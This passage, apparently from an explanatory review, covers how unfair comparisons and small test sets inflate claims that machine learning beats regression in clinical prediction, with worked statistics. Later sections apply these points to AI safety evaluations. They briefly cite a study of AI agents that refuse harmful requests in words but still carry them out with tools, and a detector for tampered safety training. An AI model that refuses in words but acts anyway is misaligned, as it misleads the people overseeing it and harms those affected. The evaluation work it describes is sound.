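
Part of the explanation may be that the regressions had no added curves or interactions, but many in the 2019 review had none either. The choice of datasets may matter more. They came from OpenML, a public collection that machine-learning researchers use to share data, and Couronné and colleagues found that their results depended noticeably on which datasets they included. *Don't dismiss logistic regression* (2020) reports an even larger lead for forests, 0.061 across 556 datasets, but these also came from OpenML, so the result is not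 independent confirmation. As its title suggests, the paper favors adding interactions to regression, which would make regression a stronger competitor.

Results for boosted trees are mixed. Mandrina and colleagues found them better than forests by 0.02. Three of their studies tested boosted trees and logistic regression on the same patients, and the results ranged from a 0.08 lead for regression to a 0.21 lead for boosted trees. The 0.21 lead came from a group of only 217 patients, so the gap of 0.016 in Issa and colleagues' far larger hip-fracture study is a better guide to what a hospital could expect.

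Newer methods may do better. These include tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables of data, and models that learn from large collections of health records. Burk and colleagues tested neither kind, and O'Donnell and colleagues stopped searching in February 2023, so their results provide little evidence on whether such models beat regression.

### When do flexible models win?

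More patients help a flexible model only if the data contain patterns for it to find. Burk and colleagues' results favour boosted models in larger datasets, but the largest lung cancer study in the table above, with nearly 138,000 patients, shows no gain. Couronné and colleagues found that the random forest's lead in accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of observations (−0.03) but a moderate one with the number of predictors (0.33).

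They also checked this within one medical dataset of 11,183 observations and seven predictors by drawing random subsets of both. The forest did worse than regression with very few predictors and better with more. Changing the number of observations from 500 to 10,000 made little difference to the gap. The forest's advantage may not keep growing as predictors are added, since the 2019 review's comparisons with more than 100 predictors, all at high risk of bias, showed no typical gain from machine learning.

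Extra predictors probably help a forest because they bring more curves and interactions. Among Mandrina and colleagues' stomach cancer studies, forests beat logistic regression by 0.08 in those that used blood tests and lost by 0.04 in those that didn't. Blood values that are dangerous when either too high or too low would produce this difference, but the comparison rests on only four studies. A statistician can also add a known curve to a regression by hand. *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies* found that none of the simulations with curved effects or effects that changed over time included those effects in the Cox model. Any win for a flexible model in those simulations shows how much the wrong formula hurt the Cox model's performance, and a careful statistician might have avoided some of that loss.

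The role of noise is less certain. Hu and colleagues argue that errors, gaps and inconsistent measurements in clinical records hide real patterns and lead flexible models to overfit random variation. This is plausible and might explain why random forests do so well on OpenML, but none of the benchmarks described here tested it by varying the amount of noise.

The type of data makes the clearest difference. Hu and colleagues accept that machine learning is better for medical images and text, where the useful patterns combine many pixels or words and nobody could write them into a regression by hand. Having many measurements does not by itself give machine learning an advantage. Burk and colleagues cite a benchmark on genetic and other molecular data in which no method significantly beat a Cox model that used only ordinary clinical facts. For a table of such facts, they advise starting with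 Cox or CoxBoost and turning to more flexible models mainly when there are signs that the Cox model's assumptions are wrong.

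## How does an unfair comparison create an apparent advantage?

Researchers can make a new method look better than it is, even without being dishonest, by weakening the baseline or inflating the new method's score. Many of the faults are ordinary decisions about data, such as how to record a patient's age, that distort the comparison because they affect one model more than the other.

### Weakening the baseline

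Suppose age is the only predictor of death after an operation. Patients who die are 75 on average and survivors are 65, and ages in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years. A model that ranks patients by exact age then has an AUC of 0.76. Now suppose a researcher tells the regression only whether each patient is over 70. About 69% of those who die are over 70, and about 69% of survivors are 70 or under. A patient who died and a survivor in the same age category now tie, which counts as half a correct pair, and the AUC falls to 0.69.

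A forest with the exact ages could therefore lead by 0.07 without finding anything that a regression would miss. This gap is 0.35 on the logit scale, about the same as the average of 0.34 in the 2019 review's high-risk comparisons. The loss would be smaller if the regression also had other good predictors in full detail.

Researchers often cut continuous predictors into groups. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* (Ma, Dhiman and colleagues, 2023) examined 118 studies published in July 2020. In 67 (57%), researchers had cut at least one continuous predictor into groups, and 40 of these studies used just two. Most gave no reason for their choice of groups. Only 18 of the 118 checked whether a predictor's effect followed a straight line or used a method that allows for a curve. The review covered regression studies in general, not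 just comparisons, so these researchers were probably not trying to make a rival method look good. But a regression baseline built the same way will be weak.

A regression can also have all the information and still be weak because nobody added the curves it needs, like the Cox models in the simulations described earlier. Comparing a forest with such a regression is fair if the claim is that forests need less expert work, since nobody had to specify the curves for the forest either. But the forest's win isn't enough to show that forests predict better than a regression built by a competent statistician.

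### Working harder on one side

Tuning can create the same imbalance. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) looked at 152 models from 62 cancer papers published in 2019. Those papers described tuning for 12 of the 39 ensembles (mostly forests and boosted trees) and 15 of the 71 other flexible models, but for only 4 of the 42 regressions.

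These figures exaggerate the imbalance, because a plain regression has no hyperparameters to tune. The equivalent effort would be to try nonlinear effects and interactions between predictors. But the papers explicitly described looking for nonlinear effects in only one of the 42 regressions, and described a planned check for interactions in only three.

The imbalance can also favour regression. For some of the models, researchers first ran a regression and then gave a forest only the predictors that the regression had kept. This could remove predictors that matter only in combination with others, which are the kind a forest should be best at using.

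### Picking the best of many

Suppose a team tries 20 variants of a new model, all exactly as good as the baseline. Each variant's measured AUC differs from its true AUC by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The team reports the variant with the highest measured AUC.

Let Φ(x) be the chance that one variant's error is less than x standard deviations. The chance that all 20 errors are less than x is then

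Φ(x)²⁰

This equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.966, or x is about 1.82. So there is an even chance that the best variant scores at least 0.018 too high. The average excess is slightly larger, at 1.87 standard deviations or about 0.019, because the best score is occasionally much too high. The baseline is measured only once, and that measurement is right on average, so the team can expect to report a lead of about 0.019 where none exists. That is larger than the forest's 0.016 lead in one of the hip-fracture studies described earlier.

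| Equally good variants tried | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.025 |

The errors are rarely independent, because researchers usually score all the variants on the same test patients. If the errors have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the excess for 20 variants is only 0.006. But a small test set can make the random error much larger than 0.01. A team can avoid the problem by choosing the winner on one set of patients and scoring it on another.

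Medical researchers try many model variants. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, counted 1,429 machine-learning models in 152 studies, more than nine per study. Among the cancer papers, Dhiman and colleagues found 28 that named a "best" model based on its performance scores.

Readers often can't tell how many models a team tried. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) re-examined the same 62 papers in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*. One paper reported only two of the five algorithms listed in its methods section, and another reported only the "most robust" of four. One abstract mentioned 29 models, although no paper described more than six in its main text.

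### Using the test patients to build the model

Choosing a model by its test score is one form of leakage. Another is using all the data to choose the predictors before setting the test patients aside. For example, if we tossed 1,000 coins for each of 100 patients, half of whom died, the tosses would have no connection to the deaths. Yet about three or four of the 1,000 coins would match the outcome in at least 65 patients or fail to match it in at least 65. Either would be equally useful to a model.

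If a researcher picks out those coins and then splits the patients into two halves, the coins will be right for about 65% of the test half too, because the test patients were used to select them. If the researcher splits the patients first and picks coins using only the training half, the coins will be right for about 50% of the test half, which is a coin's true accuracy.

Giving leaked predictors to only one model creates an advantage that will disappear with new patients. If both models receive the same leaked predictors, the comparison may still be roughly fair, although both scores are too high.

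Researchers often choose predictors by testing each one separately against the outcome. Dhiman and colleagues found this in 24 of the 52 models for which papers described how predictors were selected before modelling. Even when limited to the training data, this is a poor method because it can discard predictors that are useful only in combination. It causes leakage only if it also uses the test patients' data, and the review doesn't show how often that happened.

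### Rebalancing one side

If only 100 of 1,000 patients die, a model can be right 90% of the time by predicting that everyone survives. Researchers sometimes respond by rebalancing the training data. They may drop most of the survivors, or copy the patients who died until each appears nine times and the two groups are equal.

Copying multiplies the predicted odds of death by nine. A patient with a true risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, and a model trained on the rebalanced data will give odds of about 2.25, which is a risk of 69%. With a cut-off of 50%, this model flags everyone whose true risk is above 10%, while an ordinary regression flags only those above 50%. The rebalanced model therefore catches many more of the deaths, and a paper that reports the share of deaths caught will show a large advantage. The regression would do just as well if its cut-off were lowered to 10%. The AUC would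 hardly differ between the two models, because multiplying everyone's odds by nine doesn't change how the patients rank.

Copying patients before splitting the data is worse, because nearly every patient who died will then have copies in both the training and test sets. A forest can fit individual patients closely, so the copies inflate its test score far more than they inflate the score of a regression with a few weights.

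Dhiman and colleagues found four studies that had copied or dropped patients in this way, and none checked the model's calibration afterwards. It's unclear from the review whether these studies rebalanced the data for only one model. Rebalancing for only one model is probably uncommon, since it was the rarest of the five faults in the 2019 review.

### Why small distortions matter

These effects matter more when better algorithms bring only small gains. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that this is usually the case, because simple models capture the largest patterns and leave only small ones for complicated models. He chose ten datasets at random and compared three error rates for each: the rate from always guessing the most common class, the rate from a simple linear method developed in the 1930s, and the lowest rate he could find in the literature.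 For a diabetes dataset, these were 35%, 22% and 20%. The simple method achieved 85% of the improvement from guessing to the best published result, the lowest share among the ten datasets.

The lowest published error is also the best of many attempts, so the true remaining gain may be even smaller. Hand pointed out that changes outside the test can easily cancel a small gain. For example, a lender might define a bad customer as someone three months behind on payments, and later change this to four.

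Hand's measure can make a large difference in error rates look small. On a set of image data, the simple method achieved 91% of the possible improvement but made almost six times as many errors as the best method (8.3% against 1.4%). That difference is important if errors have serious consequences. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that methods can be overhyped and still represent important progress. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that the advances were substantial and questioned only whether they were as great in practice as people claimed. His argument is a reason to distrust small reported gains, but it doesn't show that large ones are false.

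### How common are the faults?

Andaur Navarro and colleagues applied the PROBAST checklist to studies from all medical specialties, published in 2018 and 2019. They rated one model from each study, normally the one its authors recommended, and judged 133 of the 152 models (88%) to be at high risk of bias. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, applied the same checklist to the models in the 62 cancer papers. Those papers also happened to contain 152 models, of which 128 (84%) were at high risk.

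| Fault | All specialties | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Too few patients with the outcome | 56% | 51% |
| Poor handling of missing data | 41% | 46% |
| Overfitting not properly dealt with | 39% | 55% |
| Unsuitable measures of performance | 30% | 57% |
| Poor handling of predictors, such as cutting them into groups | 22% | 38% |
| Predictors chosen by testing each one separately | 18% | 32% |

These are only the faults the reviewers could identify. The papers gave too little information to judge many other models. In the wider review, for example, 53% of the models had no clear description of how the researchers handled the predictors.

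The ratings don't measure unfair comparison directly, because PROBAST covers whether a model's own score is trustworthy and has no question about whether the researchers treated a rival equally well. This is one reason the figures here are so much higher than in the 2019 review, where just under half of the comparisons were at high risk. Dhiman and colleagues also found almost no difference between regressions (83% at high risk) and flexible models (85%). This is weak evidence that researchers treat the two equally, because the reviewers gave all the models in a paper the same answers to most of the questions unless the paper indicated otherwise.

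### From a small lead to a strong claim

The review of overinterpretation found that researchers had developed more than one model in 36 of the 62 cancer papers, and 32 of these papers compared the models in the discussion. None of the 32 listed comparison as an aim or included a calculation of how many patients were needed to detect a difference. Twelve stated directly that their machine-learning model had outperformed a regression. Most relied on the AUC, and only four also reported calibration.

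Many researchers also compared their model with someone else's published model. They did this in 32 papers, but tested both models on the same patients in only one. In the others, they compared their model's score with the score from the earlier paper, although the patients were different. They declared the new model better in 19 papers.

Dhiman and colleagues concluded that 35 of the 62 papers (56%) used words such as "superior", "accurate" or "novel" without enough evidence. This figure depends on the reviewers' judgement, as there was no established way to identify exaggeration in studies of this kind. The missing comparison aims and sample-size calculations are more objective and better evidence that these papers were not designed to show which model was best.

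### The inventor's stake

Researchers who invent a method have reasons to want it to outperform the alternatives, which they usually know less well. In *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies*, six of the ten studies tested a method their own authors had developed, and that method almost always did at least as well as the others.

The statistician Anne-Laure Boulesteix has therefore argued for neutral comparisons, of the kind that Burk and colleagues ran for survival models. Part of her argument is that journals and reviewers expect a new method to beat the old ones, so papers will report wins whether or not the methods are better. Even an honest researcher can easily settle on the datasets or settings that give the expected result when it is unclear which ones are appropriate.

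Nießl, Hoffmann, Boulesteix and a colleague (2022) tested how much these choices matter in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*. They used two published methods that sort cancer patients into subtypes (PINSPlus and NEMO) and two that look for genes whose activity differs between groups (SFMEB and MBCdeg). They reran each original study and confirmed that the method did well. Then they tested each method with the datasets, competing methods and performance measures from the other paper on the same task.

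| Method | In its own paper's design | In the other paper's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Best of four: found subtypes with different survival in 25 of 34 datasets | Among the worst three of eight on a similar count |
| NEMO | Best of eight on the same kind of count | Still the best, with 16 of 34 datasets |
| SFMEB | Highest typical AUC in 13 of 15 settings | Behind every rival in 17 of 24 settings |
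| MBCdeg | Generally good, but failed in some settings | Behind every rival in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did worse, mainly because the datasets changed. The PINSPlus result is the most surprising, since PINSPlus's own 34 datasets included all ten cancers in NEMO's design. In those datasets, PINSPlus had found a significant difference in survival for nine of the ten. The results probably differ because the two teams cleaned and filtered the data differently.

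The experiment shows that a method can win convincingly in one reasonable-looking design and lose in another. NEMO, the method that held up, was also the one whose inventors had reused the design of an earlier benchmark instead of making a new one. The experiment doesn't prove that the inventors favoured their own methods. Nießl and colleagues were less expert with the methods than their inventors, and some of the new tests may have fallen outside a method's intended use. They also found a programming error in the SFMEB study that had made SFMEB's rivals look better than they were. Four methods are too few for a general estimate, and the researchers could include only papers with public, working code.

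### The same pattern outside medicine

Hand expected substantial bias whenever inventors in any field test their own methods, and a later review of physics research found many weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard software. Of the 76 papers that reported an advantage, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast but rough machine-learning solution with a slow and very precise standard one, although the standard software also runs much faster if the user accepts a rougher answer. Others chose a slow standard method. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons, mostly from highly cited papers, with stronger baselines, and the standard method outperformed machine learning in seven. This is better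 evidence than a checklist rating because it shows what happened when someone corrected the fault. Machine learning still did better in the other three, so a weak baseline doesn't always mean a false claim. Across the review, papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

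## How much can a small test set show?

A fair comparison can still give the wrong answer, because a test set is only a sample of the cases that matter. If a new method and the baseline are equally good, the new method will come out ahead on about half of all test sets. The probability of getting a lead of a given size by chance depends on the number of test cases and on how often the two methods disagree.

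### The error in one score

Suppose a method classifies 80% of all possible cases correctly, and a researcher tests it on 500 of them. It will probably get somewhat more or fewer than 400 right. The *standard error* is the typical distance between a score on a test set and the true value. For accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of cases. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 0.018. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a score of 0.80 on this test set is compatible with a true accuracy of anything from about 0.765 to 0.835. Because n is under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many cases.

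If researchers drew many test sets and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) checked this on 24 imaging tasks in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. The number of cases needed for reliable intervals ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending partly on the performance measure. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to report confidence intervals when they submit AI-based medical devices for approval.

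These intervals account only for chance in which cases end up in the test set. Splitting the data differently or retraining with another random seed adds further variation.

### Two methods, the same cases

When two methods are tested on the same cases, only the cases that exactly one method gets right provide evidence of a difference between them. Many readers instead check whether the methods' intervals overlap. This is usually too strict, because a case that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other, so much of the error cancels out in the comparison.

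Score each case +1 if only the new method is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the difference in accuracy, d. The average of their squares is the share of cases on which exactly one method is right, D. A variance is the average square minus the squared average, so for n cases

variance of the difference = (D − d²) / n

and the standard error is the square root of this.

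Suppose the new method scores 0.80 and the baseline 0.79 on the same 500 cases, and exactly one of the two methods is right on 15% of the cases. The new method is then right in 40 of these 75 disagreements and the baseline in 35. The standard error of the difference in scores is √((0.15 − 0.0001) / 500), or about 0.017, which is larger than the difference of 0.01. If each method were equally likely to be right in a disagreement, the new method would still be right in at least 40 of the 75 about 32% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the new method is better. The evidence would be weaker still if the researcher had tested the methods on two separate sets of 500 cases, since the standard error would then be about 0.026.

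For 95% one-sided confidence that the new method is better, the lead has to be at least 1.645 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 1.645² × (D − d²) / d²

which is roughly 4,000 cases in this example. The table shows how the number changes.

| Lead in accuracy | 10% disagreement | 15% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,700 | 4,060 | 8,110 |
| 0.02 | 670 | 1,010 | 2,030 |
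| 0.05 | 110 | 160 | 320 |

A smaller lead can therefore be better evidence than a larger one if it comes from comparing methods that rarely disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) audits AI systems that answer questions about videos. One kind of change to a system altered whether the answer was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, so a 3-point gain from it was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another kind of change that did so on more questions.

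Someone planning a study needs more than 4,060 cases, because if the true lead is exactly 0.01, the measured lead will fall below the required 1.645 standard errors about half the time. Researchers often aim for 80% *power*, which means an 80% probability of detecting a difference that exists. Here that takes about 9,300 cases.

Small test sets also exaggerate the leads that reach statistical significance. If two methods disagree on 15% of 500 cases, a lead must reach about 0.028 to be significant. If the new method's true lead is 0.01, every significant result in its favour will overstate that lead at least almost threefold.

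### Rare outcomes

A large test set may contain very few of the cases that matter most. In one of the hip-fracture studies described earlier, only 26 of the 177 test patients died. A standard formula gives an AUC of 0.80 on such a test set a standard error of about 0.054. Ten times as many survivors would reduce this only to 0.052, because each of the few deaths would still have a large influence on the AUC. Ten times as many deaths would reduce it to 0.021. Even if the errors in the two models' AUCs had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.024, which is larger than the forest's lead of 0.016.

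Medical guidance therefore bases sample size on the number of events rather than the number of patients. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset and tested six published models on them. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites similar advice: at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, and preferably more than 250 of each. Many studies don't meet these minimums. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* warns that small validation studies can lead to misleading claims about how models compare.

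AI safety has the same problem whenever the harmful behaviour is rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur (2026), who works for the research arm of the security company APIsec, calculates how much a test shows when it finds no harmful answers. The example is a test with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection. Suppose we want to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts or to only 0.5%. The chance of seeing no harmful answers is about 0.5% if the true rate is 1%, and 7.4% if it is 0.5%, so a clean result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances are 59% and 77%, and a clean result is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

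Showing that a safety method has reduced a rare harm is even harder. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, a researcher needs about 3,700 prompts for the original model and another 3,700 for the improved one. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number needed, but the method must still correct at least five harmful answers, and cause no new ones, to reach 95% one-sided confidence. If the method had no real effect, four changed answers would all be corrections one time in 16. If the method corrects the answers to 0.5% of prompts, finding five corrections will take about 1,000 prompts.

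### Claims at one imaging conference

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often small test sets undermine published claims. Christodoulou also led the 2019 review of machine learning and regression. The new study examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective conference on medical image computing, of which 126 were about classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, and 221 were about segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour.

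More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method did better than others, usually with the best score in bold type. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. More than half reported no measure of uncertainty. Some gave a standard deviation, but it was often taken across cross-validation folds or training runs, which doesn't measure the error due to a limited test set.

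Among papers with a separate test set, the median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation. The median gap between the two best methods was 0.01 for both tasks. For segmentation, this gap is in the Dice score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the predicted region overlaps with the correct one. The worked example above, with 500 cases and a lead of 0.01, is therefore typical of classification papers.

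For each paper with enough information, the researchers estimated the probability of a false claim, meaning the probability that the method ranked second was really at least as good as the one ranked first. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers.

These percentages come from only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers. The rest lacked a separate test set, didn't report the most common performance measure for at least two methods, or didn't give the test set's size. The 86% is 37 of the 43 classification papers, and the 83 classification papers left out may have been better or worse.

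### How they estimated the probability

The calculation for classification starts from the disagreements, as in the paired formula. If the two accuracies are p_A and p_B, and both methods are right on a share s of the n images, then

- only the best method is right on n(p_A − s) images
- only the second-best is right on n(p_B − s) images

The researchers used a *Bayesian* method, which starts with a distribution of beliefs and updates it with the data. Before seeing the results, they treated every possible combination of four shares of cases as equally likely: both methods right, only the first right, only the second right, and neither right. The observed counts then make some combinations more probable than others. A computer draws many combinations from the updated distribution and counts how often the second method is at least as accurate as the first. In the example with 40 wins against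 35, this happens in about 28% of draws.

Papers almost never report s, so the researchers had to estimate it from other tasks. They ran five kinds of neural network on 12 imaging tasks and found that two networks were both right on a median of 67% of images. Setting s to 0.67 in the example raises the disagreement from 15% to 25% and the probability of a false claim from 28% to 33%.

The borrowed value is impossible for some papers. Two methods with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.89 must both be right on at least 79% of images, because their errors cover at most 21%. The researchers then used the nearest possible value, here 79%. Using 79% assumes that the two methods never fail on the same image, which is unlikely because some images are hard for every method. If both were right on 85% of 500 images, the probability of a false claim would be 23% instead of 31%. The estimates for pairs of very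 accurate methods are therefore probably too high. For pairs with accuracies below 0.67, the nearest possible value instead makes the disagreement as small as possible, so those estimates are probably too low.

Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with agreement values of 0.47 and 0.83, the quartiles from their 12 tasks, and reached the same overall conclusion. This is reassuring for most papers, but when both methods have accuracies above about 0.92, their agreement must be higher than 0.83, so the repeat doesn't test the assumption for those papers.

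For segmentation, each image has its own Dice score, so the calculation uses the spread of the differences between the two methods' scores. The researchers took the correlation between methods (0.67) from a public competition and estimated most of the standard deviations, because few papers reported them. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, a lead of 0.01 on 62 images has about a 26% chance of being false. Segmentation papers did better despite their smaller test sets because a Dice score carries more information than a right-or-wrong result.

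### Why 86% of the claims are not false

A paper counts towards the 86% if its claim has more than a 5% chance of being false. A claim with a 6% chance of being false is probably true, but it counts as much as one with a 45% chance. No claim can have much more than a 50% chance of being false, because the method the paper calls best scored higher than the others.

To estimate how many claims are false, we should instead average their probabilities of being false. In the classification papers, 58% of the claims have a probability between 30% and 50%, 28% have one between 5% and 30%, and 14% have one of 5% or below. The average must therefore be between about 19% and 38%, and for segmentation between about 9% and 23%. If the estimates are right, most of the claims are true, but a large minority are false.

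The true share could be higher. The calculation assumes beforehand that large differences between methods are as plausible as tiny ones. If most new methods are nearly the same as the old ones, a small lead is weaker evidence than the calculation implies. The calculation also doesn't account for choosing the best of several variants on the test set, which can inflate the lead. The true share could also be lower, because researchers usually have some reason to expect their new method to work, and the calculation leaves that out too.

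The conclusion about sample size depends less on these assumptions. Christodoulou and colleagues found that a test set needs at least 4,000 images, eight times the median, to support a lead of 0.01 in accuracy, which matches the paired formula. Segmentation needs about ten times the median. Their group has since built the method into an online tool, DKFZ's *Claims Reloaded*, which reviewers can use to check a paper's claims.

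### Tests of language models

The same statistics apply outside medicine. Miller (2024), who works at the AI company Anthropic, applied them to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller recommended reporting standard errors, comparing models question by question and calculating in advance how many questions are needed. In one example, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions.

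Language models may answer the same question differently each time, which adds noise to the results. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. But repetition can't remove the error that comes from having only 198 questions.

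A bigger problem is that many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. On one reading test, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large after allowing for these groups.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a test score varies when problems share templates, using school mathematics problems made by changing the details in each template. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, a small model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten versions each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

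The usual formula for how much grouping increases the standard error is

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Here m is 10 and ρ is about 0.74, which gives 2.8. By this formula, the 100 problems from ten templates provide about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The effect was much weaker for programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software project had a typical correlation of only about 0.03. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0.

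Safety tests often contain several wordings of the same question or request, so counting every item can overstate a test's effective size. One remedy is to resample whole groups of related wordings when calculating the interval, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases. This works poorly with very few groups. In Qiu's test with ten templates, such intervals contained the true score 85% of the time, much better than 51% but still short of 95%.

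The standard formula is also unreliable for small tests, even when the questions are unrelated. If a detector is right on all 20 of 20 cases, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval, an older alternative, runs from about 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, which is a small error compared with the effect of ignoring strong grouping.

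### How often do AI researchers check?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper later describes this as the share that did "any statistical testing", but the figure includes papers that only gave error bars, so the share with an actual test may be lower. The 16.0% figure is close to the rates at the imaging conference, although the two reviews aren't directly comparable because this one covered papers that introduced tests rather than new methods. Only 8.1% of the papers concerned alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as intended.

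Error bars are also sometimes too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

An average over many tasks can also hide that the lead comes from only a few of them. *Position* (Oh, 2026) compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards. It checked whether the average lead was more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the leads across tasks, whether the leading model won on more than 60% of tasks, and whether it would stay ahead without the fifth of the tasks most favourable to it. More than half of the pairs failed at least one check. Failing a check doesn't make the higher average false, but it counts against a general claim that one model is better.

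Some recent safety papers report how precise their results are. *ShallowDefend* (2026) tests a defence against harmful requests spread over several turns of a conversation. It uses 3,738 conversations from five collections and gives a 95% interval for every main result. One version's average lead over the strongest baseline is nearly nine times the half-width of its interval, so chance in the choice of conversations does not plausibly explain the lead. The paper acknowledges that the evidence for its other safety conclusions varies in strength.

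*Mind the GAP* (2026) studied whether AI agents that refuse harmful requests in words still carry them out using software tools. With about 252 results per model and condition, the study had 80% power to detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points. Those results included three runs of each case, which are not independent. When only one run of each case was kept, 13 of the 16 significant differences remained significant.

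Other safety methods have been tested on far less data. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents a detector that uses a model's activations to check whether someone has altered its safety training. Each model's score comes from 16 pairs of prompts, and a score of 3.5 counts as a pass. The researchers calculated 95% intervals for 42 scores, and 26 (62%) included the pass mark. They recommend reporting the lower end of the interval instead of the score. On that basis, four of the seven models trained to follow instructions fell below the pass mark for harmful content.

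## How much does a result depend on the data split and the random seed?

The confidence intervals in the previous section treat a trained model as fixed. If the researchers split their data differently or retrained with a new random seed, they would get a different model, and a different method might perform best. The results can change a lot for some methods and barely at all for others.

### Sources of variation

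Several things can change when a team repeats an experiment on the same dataset:

- the cases in the test set
- the cases that train the model
- the random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices, such as a network's starting weights
- the tuning run, which may settle on different hyperparameters
- for a language model, the sampling of outputs, since the model usually picks each token partly at random

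*Split variance* is the variation in the score when a new split changes both the training cases and the test cases. This invented example compares a regression with a forest on five random splits of the same patients. Each split has 361 patients for training and 155 for testing, as in the sarcoma study.

| Split | AUC of regression | AUC of forest | Regression's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
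| 2 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.72 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.02 |

Regression does better on average, but a team that used only one split, as many in the 2019 review did, might happen to get split 3 and report that the forest did better. Readers would be unable to tell that the split was unusual.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation uses the data more fully because every patient serves as a test case. The average score over ten parts, or *folds*, depends less on luck than the score from one split.

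This average is more useful for comparing methods than for judging one finished model. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models built in the same way on other samples better than it estimates the error of the model built on the sample at hand. A hospital about to install a model cares about the error of that particular model.

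If researchers use the same folds to choose the hyperparameters and to report the score, the score will be too high, just as the best of 20 equal variants scores too high. *Nested cross-validation* prevents this by putting one cross-validation inside another. The researchers set one fold aside, tune the model by cross-validation on the remaining patients, refit it with the best settings, and then score it on the fold they set aside. They repeat this for every fold. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings, this takes 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 model fits.

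Bates and colleagues use the name "nested cross-validation" for a different procedure, which repeats cross-validation on parts of the data to estimate how uncertain its result is. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) points out that this procedure also requires many model fits.

### Why the errors look too small

The scores from ten folds share some of their error, because any two of the training sets have eight of their nine parts in common, and every patient who is a test case in one fold helps to train the models for the other nine. This shared error doesn't show up as differences between the scores, so dividing their standard deviation by √10, as if the folds were ten independent experiments, gives a standard error that leaves it out.

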